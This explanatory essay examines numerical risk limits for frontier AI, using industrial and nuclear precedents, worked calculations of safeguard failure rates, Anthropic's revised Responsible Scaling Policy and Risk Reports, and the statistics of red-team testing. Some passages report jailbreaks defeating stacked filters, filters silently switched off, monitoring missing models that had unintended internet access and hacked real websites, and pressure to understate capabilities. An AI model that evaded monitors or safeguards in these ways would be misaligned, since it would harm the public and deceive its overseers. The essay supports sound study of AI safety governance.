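The legal test for the middle band comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. A business owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a safety measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". Suppose a machine guard would prevent one death over the life of a factory, and the regulator values preventing that death at £2 million. A guard that cost £3 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP the owner would probably have to install it, but not one that cost £200 million. Before making the comparison, the owner also has to subtract any savings the measure brings, such as lower replacement costs (HSE's *HID's approach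 to ALARP decisions*).

The judgment gives no ratio at which a disproportion becomes gross. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report that critics find ALARP vague and blame it for harmful risk aversion and stifling innovation. The phrase "reasonably practicable" would give little help to a company that wants to know in advance whether it may release a model.

However, HSE says that the fixed limits "rarely bite", because most British industries do much better. In 1999–2000, construction killed one worker in 21,438 and mining one in 14,564, both well inside the limit of one in 1,000. These industries still have a duty to keep reducing the risk. An AI company that only had to meet a threshold would have no such duty, and once it had met the limit, it could respond to any further improvement in safety by releasing a more dangerous model.

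HSE proposes a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. The criterion comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where government ministers judged the risk just tolerable after some improvements.

Scaling that limit in proportion, from 50 deaths to the eight billion people now alive, would give a tolerable frequency of one in 800 billion per year, which is far stricter than Russell's one in 100 million. A Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe would tighten the limit further, since it requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times less likely. The scaled-up figure isn't suitable as a limit, because HSE intends its criterion only for major industrial sites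 and the calculation ignores AI's possible benefits. But weighing risks doesn't necessarily produce a looser limit than demanding near-certainty.

### From a risk limit to a capability limit

For AI, Koessler and colleagues propose an arrangement close to the NRC's. A company or, preferably, a regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Experts then map how a model could cause harm and estimate how capable it would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company mainly uses this threshold, not the risk estimate, to decide whether to proceed.

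They prefer this indirect route, as companies do, because capabilities are easier to test than risks. But capability thresholds set without a risk limit are somewhat arbitrary. A company might unknowingly choose a threshold for hacking that permits 50 times as much expected harm as its threshold for biology.

Koessler and colleagues think a risk estimate should inform a decision without settling it. An estimate above the limit might oblige the company to run more thorough tests with outsiders, or to tell its board or the regulator, who could have the power to veto a release. A company could also keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lenient, if it had good reasons to distrust the estimates or if the capability had substantial benefits. This freedom is sensible while the estimates are poor, but a company in a hurry could use it to justify ignoring an estimate it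 dislikes. To help guard against estimates that are merely convenient, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check them, or that separate assessors could each estimate one step of an attack, such as acquiring a biological weapon or releasing it.

Whoever sets the limit also has to decide what to count. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of the three main hazards of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. If an AI regulator set a limit for each type of misuse and then kept adding types, the total permitted risk would grow without anyone deciding that it should.

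Koessler and colleagues think where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, the limit should usually apply to the marginal risk. But if companies can include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each can justify being reckless by predicting that the others will be.

SaferAI, a research organization, has published a more detailed scheme by Campos and colleagues that connects three quantities. The first is the risk tolerance, their term for a risk threshold. The second is a key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, which measures something that makes the model dangerous. The third is a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Once a developer sets any two, the third follows. If the safeguards can't reach the required level, the developer has to pause development.

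Campos and colleagues illustrate a risk tolerance with a hypothetical limit: "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit would allow about one such event a decade. Many voters would find this shocking, but they can at least object to the number because it is written down.

A developer needs a risk model to connect the three quantities. Touzet and colleagues, also mostly at SaferAI, define this as a step-by-step scenario leading from the source of danger to the harm, with estimates of how likely and severe the harm is. They complain that companies mostly publish measurements of what their models can do, which are only an input to such a calculation. One formula they cite multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous ability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm.

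### A worked example

Suppose a regulator worried about chemical attacks borrows HSE's figure and requires that the chance of a model helping someone to kill 50 or more people stay below one in 5,000 per year. The rest of the numbers are invented. Each year, 20 people ask the model for help with such an attack. One in 10 of those who get help obtains the materials, one in 20 of those makes a working weapon, and one in five of the weapons kills at least 50 people. None of the attackers could have succeeded without the model.

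If the safeguards fail for a fraction f of the 20 people, the yearly chance of an attack on this scale is roughly

20 × f × (1/10) × (1/20) × (1/5) = 0.02 × f.

For this to stay below one in 5,000 (0.0002), f can be at most 0.01, which means the safeguards have to stop at least 99 of every 100 people who try.

That is a failure rate per person. If each person makes 100 independent attempts, the safeguards can fail on only about one attempt in 10,000. The regulator therefore needs a refusal rate of 99.99%, even though it began with a limit 20,000 times looser than Russell's, for a much smaller harm. Weighing risk and cost can lead to a near-certain target, but a regulator who sets the target this way knows what it is for and when to change it.

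The same calculation can start from the safeguards and give a limit on the model's capability. Suppose the company's best safeguards fail for one person in 100 and it can't improve them. The capability threshold is then the level at which one in 20 of the people with materials could make a working weapon with the model's help, and the model must not exceed it. A new model that raised the figure to one in two would need safeguards that failed for only one person in 1,000, and under SaferAI's scheme the company would have to stop until it had them.

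Unfortunately, the answer is no more reliable than the least reliable estimate used to calculate it. The table shows how the answer changes if one or two of the true values are ten times higher or lower than the regulator estimated.

| True values compared with the estimates | Expected attacks per year without safeguards | People for whom safeguards may fail |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.02 | 1 in 100 |
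| One link ten times higher | 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One link ten times lower | 0.002 | 1 in 10 |
| Two links ten times higher | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two links ten times lower | 0.0002 | All of them |

If two of the estimates are each off by a factor of ten, the model might need safeguards 100 times better than the regulator calculated, or none at all. Errors of this size are plausible when nobody knows how many people want to carry out a chemical attack. Experts can estimate some of the missing numbers. In one method that Touzet and colleagues describe, researchers show cybersecurity experts tasks that a model can solve, and ask how likely attackers with access to that model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. These estimates are better than none, but the experts are still guessing about something they haven't seen.

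Even correct estimates can give the wrong answer if the links depend on each other, and Touzet and colleagues criticize much published work for neglecting this. Suppose that two of the 20 people are trained chemists who each have a one-in-two chance of making the weapon, and that the other 18 have no chance. The average is still one in 20. Suppose also that the safeguards stop all 18 amateurs but fail for one chemist in 10, so that the average failure rate is still one in 100. The yearly chance of an attack is now

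2 × (1/10) × (1/10) × (1/2) × (1/5) = 0.002,

or one in 500, which is ten times the limit. Both averages were right, but multiplying them was a mistake because the people who are best at getting past safeguards are also best at making weapons. This seems likely to be true of many real attackers.

### Is AI too different?

The shortage of historical data on AI is also an objection to comparing it with aircraft and reactors. At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI companies and researchers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the organizers, some participants raised this objection and added that the most advanced AI systems are new by definition and keep changing. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

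The reply is partly right, because the nuclear industry and its regulators didn't wait for a long record of meltdowns. Touzet and colleagues date the first systematic estimate of reactor accident risks to 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. An NRC history lists early proposals for numerical goals from the reactor safety advisory committee and from industry bodies, alongside the policy statement of 1983. But the industry was already about two decades old in 1975, and its engineers could estimate the chance of a rare accident from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, whose failures are common enough to measure. Touzet and colleagues say that AI systems have no comparable parts that anyone can evaluate independently.

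The nuclear precedent is therefore a good reason to start estimating risk, though it does little to justify trusting the estimates. Estimating may still be worthwhile because a risk model can show which combination of failures to worry about even when its final number is wrong. Three Mile Island, for example, involved a cascade of equipment failures and human errors that the older pass-or-fail analyses struggled to predict but the new probabilistic methods could represent.

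Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that no company can foresee or answer for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues accept the point but note that courts face the same difficulty and don't hold people liable for everything they help to cause. They suggest that limits are especially justified where a single event could do great harm and no other business that a court could hold responsible stands between the developer and the harm. Such a limit would cover the chemical attack above but not slower harms such as job losses, which a government would have to handle in some other way.

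### The values behind the numbers

Participants at the summit also warned that a precise probability can hide how far a limit depends on value judgments. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of existing limits in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and the industry. Some of that 100,000-fold spread reflects differences between tunnels and trucks, but probably not all of it. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country. Few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis, and the main exception, shipping, took its ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and measured the benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than to the company whose model helped make it.

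Averages can hide unfairness as well. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain in the late 1990s, a risk that HSE would normally regard as broadly acceptable. It stepped up enforcement anyway, because some landlords were saving the cost of a simple safety check while their tenants, many of them young, bore the risk. HSE acknowledges that the boundaries between its bands reflect the "value preferences of stakeholders" and says that its figures are guidelines to interpret with common sense.

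A company that releases a model makes these value judgments even if nobody states a number, because it accepts some level of risk on behalf of everyone else, whether or not it has estimated that level. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the limit, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm would fall on outsiders. If a regulator publishes a limit of one in 5,000, those outsiders have a specific figure to dispute, as long as the regulator also publishes its assumptions and doesn't present the figure as a scientific finding.

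On the worst harms, some people who favor numerical limits end up close to Russell's position. Touzet and colleagues observe that all five industries they reviewed combine probabilities with requirements that a system must meet however unlikely the danger. The US Navy's submarine safety program goes furthest. It doesn't certify submarines based on probability estimates, because nobody can verify them, and instead requires measurements and tests showing, for example, that the hull is strong enough. Touzet and colleagues conclude that the probability of the gravest AI harms "must be zero", and that researchers urgently need to develop AI whose safety they can prove.

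A firm safety requirement specifies what a design has to withstand, and some risk always remains beyond it. An airliner that can survive any single failure may still crash after two, which is why the FAA also sets a limit for combinations of failures. An AI regulator could still borrow the single-failure rule by requiring that no single broken safeguard be enough to cause a catastrophe. It would then have to check that the safeguards don't share a weakness. If a company uses one language model to refuse dangerous requests and a close copy of it to screen the answers, the same jailbreak may defeat both.

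## The case for reachable goals and honest risk reports

People who favor reachable goals and honest risk reports think that requiring near-certain safety misdirects effort. They argue that a company that can't meet such a requirement gains little by working towards it and a lot by claiming that it doesn't apply yet.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 the company dropped the policy's central promise, which was not to proceed without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained at length how he thought the promise had affected the people who had to keep it.

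### The promise

Under the 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, each level of dangerous ability required a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. ASL-3, the first demanding level, was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it intentionally left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about such models.

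The requirements were mostly qualitative. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presents the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable. But when Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed an earlier version, they found that Anthropic had not stated how much risk it would accept.

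The higher levels came close to requiring a guarantee because of the attackers a company would have to stop. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood these levels to require that state-backed hackers couldn't steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief with the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. The research institute RAND grades protection against such theft, and Anthropic quotes it as saying that the top grade, Security Level 5, is "currently not possible". The next step was slightly less difficult than that quote suggests. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with RAND's Level 4, which is one grade lower but is also meant to stop states from stealing the weights.

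The promise also had an exception, which became broader over time. The 2023 version allowed for an extreme emergency. Starting with the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment was conditional in principle.

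In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Later that month, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether its new model was dangerous enough to need them. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity". A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

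By early 2026, Anthropic had the same problem with a second threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgment than the company would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later and contained neither that threshold nor the promise to pause.

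### What Karnofsky saw

Karnofsky helped invent this kind of policy in 2023, together with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite a month later. He says his main goals for such policies were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks, not to make a company stop on its own.

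Karnofsky reports one clear gain in resistance to jailbreaks. Researchers gave priority to Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen requests and answers, largely because the policy required strong protection against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Engineers also had to build the filters into live products and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure that partners who offered Claude on their own platforms used the same filters. Many of these people were busy with other things and disagreed about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks they cooperated because everyone knew the company had publicly set this goal, but he is less sure that it deserved so much of their time.

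The policy had mixed results for security. It made Anthropic build up its security work faster, but much of that work went into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how quickly data can leave the company's systems. Karnofsky worries that this took priority over duller measures against a wider range of threats. Employees also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it included stopping technically skilled colleagues with authorized access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard without some of the new measures.

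He says the urgency disappeared with ASL-4. Leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security step by step and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

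Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Announcing that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company, and he thought it would have done the public little good. He says he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wished the pressure weren't there.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why an unreachable target might have this effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's testers will declare that its new model has crossed a threshold. If they do and the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to stop. The chance of having to stop is then

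P(testers declare a crossing) × P(safeguards are not ready).

The company can spend a year working on the safeguards, which raises its chance of being ready from 40% to 80% if the safeguards are reachable, and from 1% to 2% if they are nearly unreachable. Or it can put its effort into arguing that the model is harmless, which lowers the chance of a declaration from 50% to 40%.

| Required safeguards | Chance of having to stop if it does neither | After working on safeguards | After arguing about the threshold |
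|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 30% | 10% | 24% |
| Nearly unreachable | 49.5% | 49% | 39.6% |

When the safeguards are reachable, a company that wants to avoid stopping does best to build them, but when they are nearly unreachable, a year of work on them barely helps, and arguing helps about 20 times as much. A harsher penalty increases the temptation to argue without making the work more useful.

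Karnofsky concludes that a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. He says he runs five kilometers faster when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record. By "robustly beneficial" he means that the goal should still be worth the effort if circumstances change. If it isn't, he fears, staff will meet only the letter of the requirement and resent safety work in general.

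### How much the account can prove

Karnofsky has a personal stake in this account. He designed the policy he is defending, Anthropic employs him, and he stood to gain a fortune when the company went public, because his wife is one of its founders. But some of what he says is awkward for Anthropic. He admits to heavy pressure to declare models harmless, and the company's own announcement gives other reasons for the change but doesn't mention this one.

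Drake Thomas supports part of Karnofsky's account. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Thomas as saying that the original approach distorted both incentives and the company's view of the evidence. But both Thomas and Karnofsky work at Anthropic, and neither gives an example of a judgment that the pressure changed, so an outsider can't check Karnofsky's belief that the judgments were reasonable.

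The comparison between ASL-3 and ASL-4 also doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because ASL-4 was both harder and largely undefined. Karnofsky himself calls its goals "daunting and abstract". People may have lost motivation because nobody had told them what to build, and an equally hard but precise target might have worked better. ASL-3 was itself demanding, so Karnofsky's account of its success supports strict requirements as long as a company can meet them.

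The policy's share of the gain is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe Anthropic without a policy. Anthropic says that some other companies have built similar filters against biological weapons. Those companies may have copied Anthropic, or all of them may have been responding to the same danger. Anthropic's experience makes it plausible that a requirement of near-certain safety can distort a company's work, but one company's experience can't show how often this happens.

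### What replaced it

Anthropic's main public argument for version 3.0 is about competition, and it would apply even if the old policy had distorted nothing. The danger to the world depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table simplifies the two lists.

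| If a model could | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
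| Commit serious sabotage where people rely on it heavily | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams | Pursue security research, monitor all critical AI development, assess its models' behavior and get outside reviews | Make a strong argument that even attackers backed by top states, or the company's own CEO, won't gain much ability to cause a catastrophe |

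The near-certain goals remain in the right-hand column, but only as advice. The plan in the last row is a list of actions, and Anthropic could complete them all and still have a model that a foreign government could steal.

Many of these tasks come from the second new element, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It was moderately confident it would do this by January 1, 2027, and declared success on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April.

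That is roughly the kind of goal Karnofsky hoped for, because it was specific, had a deadline and might have failed. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and beating the bug bounty doesn't show how many jailbreaks neither method found. A company that chooses its own targets can also include a few that it is sure to reach. Another of Anthropic's early goals was merely to launch some ambitious security research projects. By April it had done so and replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

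The third element is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promises every three to six months. It has to assess the overall risk from the company's models, including some used only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest than those the old policy would have produced. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, so whoever writes one has to reach that conclusion. Someone writing a Risk Report only has to describe the risk, "whatever it is", and the company doesn't have to stop if the risk is high.

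Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause if it saw fit, and later that month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May it changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still the latest version on Anthropic's policy page (2026) in early December.

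### A broken promise

Several of the harshest critics agree that the old policy was unworkable. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thanks Anthropic for admitting it early. Oliver Habryka, who is well known in the AI safety community, says Anthropic was right to drop the policy but should never have published it and should answer for breaking its word. They object that people relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for the company, support it or stop criticizing it.

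Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the text supports him. But employees often described the policy differently, and the critics seem to be right that this made it sound binding. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses to the mast. Thomas concedes that much of the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and says this showed "pretty poor judgement". Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression.

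Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, adds that the promise helped Anthropic argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas replies that the aim was to show that such commitments worked so that governments would turn them into law. Both accounts could be true. Anthropic says that laws in California and New York now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Karnofsky acknowledges that no government has come close to requiring a pause.

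Critics also ask why Anthropic didn't wait until it had to choose between stopping and breaking its promise, since invoking the exception then might have alarmed the public into action. Karnofsky expects it would have had the opposite effect. In the zone of ambiguity, a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. If it stopped, he thinks, it would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. If it invoked the exception and carried on, everyone would learn that companies drop such promises as soon as they become inconvenient. He doesn't rule out a future pause, and says he has privately written down when one might be right.

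This argument depends on political conditions that Anthropic can influence. One commenter told Karnofsky that if the company's leaders wanted the public to support a slowdown, they should have spent the previous years calling for one. Williams and Freund also thought that Anthropic was pushing less hard for regulation than its own reasoning required. That criticism is somewhat weaker now. Two months after calling on the industry to slow down, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

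### Soft goals and motivated reasoning

The old policy was supposed to stop Anthropic from making excuses later, which is also why Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want companies to set risk thresholds before they build a model. With the new policy, a company under commercial pressure decides case by case whether the benefits of going ahead are worth the risk. Mowshowitz expects competitors' recklessness to become an almost universal excuse. He thinks aspirations are useful but calls them "weak precommitment devices when you decide you won't do the thing later". Chris Painter of METR likes the new reports but worries about "frog-boiling", in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

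Karnofsky replies that missing a goal still embarrasses the company, annoys its leaders and affects performance reviews. He believes these consequences did more to make the old policy effective than the threat of a pause did. He admits that a company could publish worthless roadmaps and reports, but hopes that outsiders will compare them and shame the companies that lag behind. This seems plausible for Anthropic, which employs many people who care about safety. It is less convincing for a company without such employees. Williams and Freund fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

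They still lean towards approving the change. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much its own models added to the danger. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought dropping the promise was a smaller loss than others did.

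If a company is tempted to misjudge its own models under the pressure Karnofsky describes, an outsider could judge them instead. In the invented example above, the company could then no longer argue with its own testers, though it would still have some chances to influence the decision. An outside judge would not make an unreachable target any more motivating, because a year of work would still only reduce the chance of having to stop from 49.5% to 49%. A reachable target would give people a reason to work, but the company would still judge itself. A regulator could set a reachable target and also require an outside judge.

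In version 3.4, Anthropic says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Karnofsky agrees that companies can't be left to decide this themselves. But version 3.0 required an outside review only for extremely capable models, and only if Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. Karnofsky explained that such reviews are risky and untested. A company can't easily rebut an unfair reviewer without revealing secrets, and many potential reviewers are nonprofits that might hope for donations from the company's employees. Williams and Freund reply that a firm promise to work with outside reviewers would encourage suitable organizations to form.

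### The first Risk Reports

Karnofsky's prediction that Risk Reports would be more honest can now be tested, at least roughly. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on AI automating research. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low, but said the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, and agreed only because better evidence had since appeared elsewhere. The mistake may have been careless, but it favored the company, and it happened in a report that could no longer trigger a pause.

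The August report revealed much more. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had not worked on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The failure lasted from May 2025, when the company activated ASL-3, until April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Nobody noticed because a setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of those came from the company's own teams or from people deliberately testing for dangerous answers.

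So the policy's clearest success had a large gap when Karnofsky described it in February. The filters may have been very good at stopping jailbreaks, but they were not running for these users. A laboratory pass rate would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic found and published the problem, and downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. In the same report, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

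Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first skeptical of such reports. He changed his mind ("It turns out I was wrong") because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it didn't have to. Because Mowshowitz is a critic, his account is better evidence for Karnofsky's view than Karnofsky's own testimony. Mowshowitz still disputes some of the report's reasoning. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably catch a model that misbehaved badly, yet it had earlier failed to notice that models in one test had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and had hacked real websites in three incidents. He also expects the company to adjust its thresholds whenever a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless.

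The threshold for automated research soon showed how much can depend on wording. Under version 3.4, a model can cross it by doubling the pace of AI progress. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even with the pause removed, the company was evidently still tempted to place itself below the threshold.

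Readers know about the difference because an outsider saw both versions, and the terms of such access matter a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders can't fully check those conclusions.

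## Whether testing can show near-certainty

An outside judge can hold a company to a near-certain target only if evidence could show that the company has met it. The most obvious evidence is a long test with no failures, but arithmetic limits how much such a test can show.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability p and that the trials are independent. It then gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures can reject, at 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest value left over is the upper confidence bound:

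(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the number of clean trials a tester needs to reject a given failure rate.

| Failure rate to reject | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

The trials can also be hours of operation. To show that an aircraft system meets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without one. They could shorten the wait by running many copies at once. Stuart Russell's limit on extinction risk, one in 100 million per year, would take 300 million years to test, and nobody could shorten that wait because there is only one world to test. The four years since the release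 of ChatGPT rule out only a yearly risk above about 53%, and even that overstates the evidence, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to eight widely used test suites for language models. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, so a model that answers none of them harmfully could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest suite has 2,100 prompts, which is too few to show that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%. But seven of the eight are large enough to show that it is below 1%, and Kaur objects to critics who call such tests worthless. The tests are good at detecting common failures but very bad at finding rare ones. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts has a 95% chance of passing every prompt in AdvBench.

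The bound is lowest, at about 3/n, when the model never fails during the test. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/n. A service that barely passes the Chinese test, with 15 wrong answers out of 300, could fail on up to about 7.6% of the question bank.

Under the rule, developers can also fail the test even if their models meet the target. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials on average meets a 0.1% target, but has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail less than once in 28,000 trials, so a regulator who demands proof of 0.1% is in effect demanding a model about 28 times better.

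### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Two papers from 1993 examine whether engineers could avoid such long tests for software that controls aircraft and reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli say that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

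One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why progress slows. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

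Engineers can also try redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that engineers can't assume independence without checking for joint failures, and when the versions are reliable, joint failures are too rare to observe.

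The same problem affects AI companies that combine several safeguards. Suppose a model refuses all but one in 1,000 harmful requests and a filter catches all but one in 1,000 harmful answers. A company could multiply these rates and claim a combined failure rate of one in a million. But to check that claim directly, testers would need to run three million trials of the two together without a failure, as many as if they had never tested each one separately.

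Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a program has run for t hours without failing. They calculate a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. A program must therefore survive a billion hours before the observer can give it even odds of surviving a billion more. An observer could start with a more favorable opinion, for example because the developer has a good record. But if a method has worked in all n previous projects, their formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will work in the next one, so after ten successes out of ten there is still a one-in-12 chance of failure. They think that combining such evidence with tests supports somewhat stronger claims, but not by the several orders of magnitude that the targets require.

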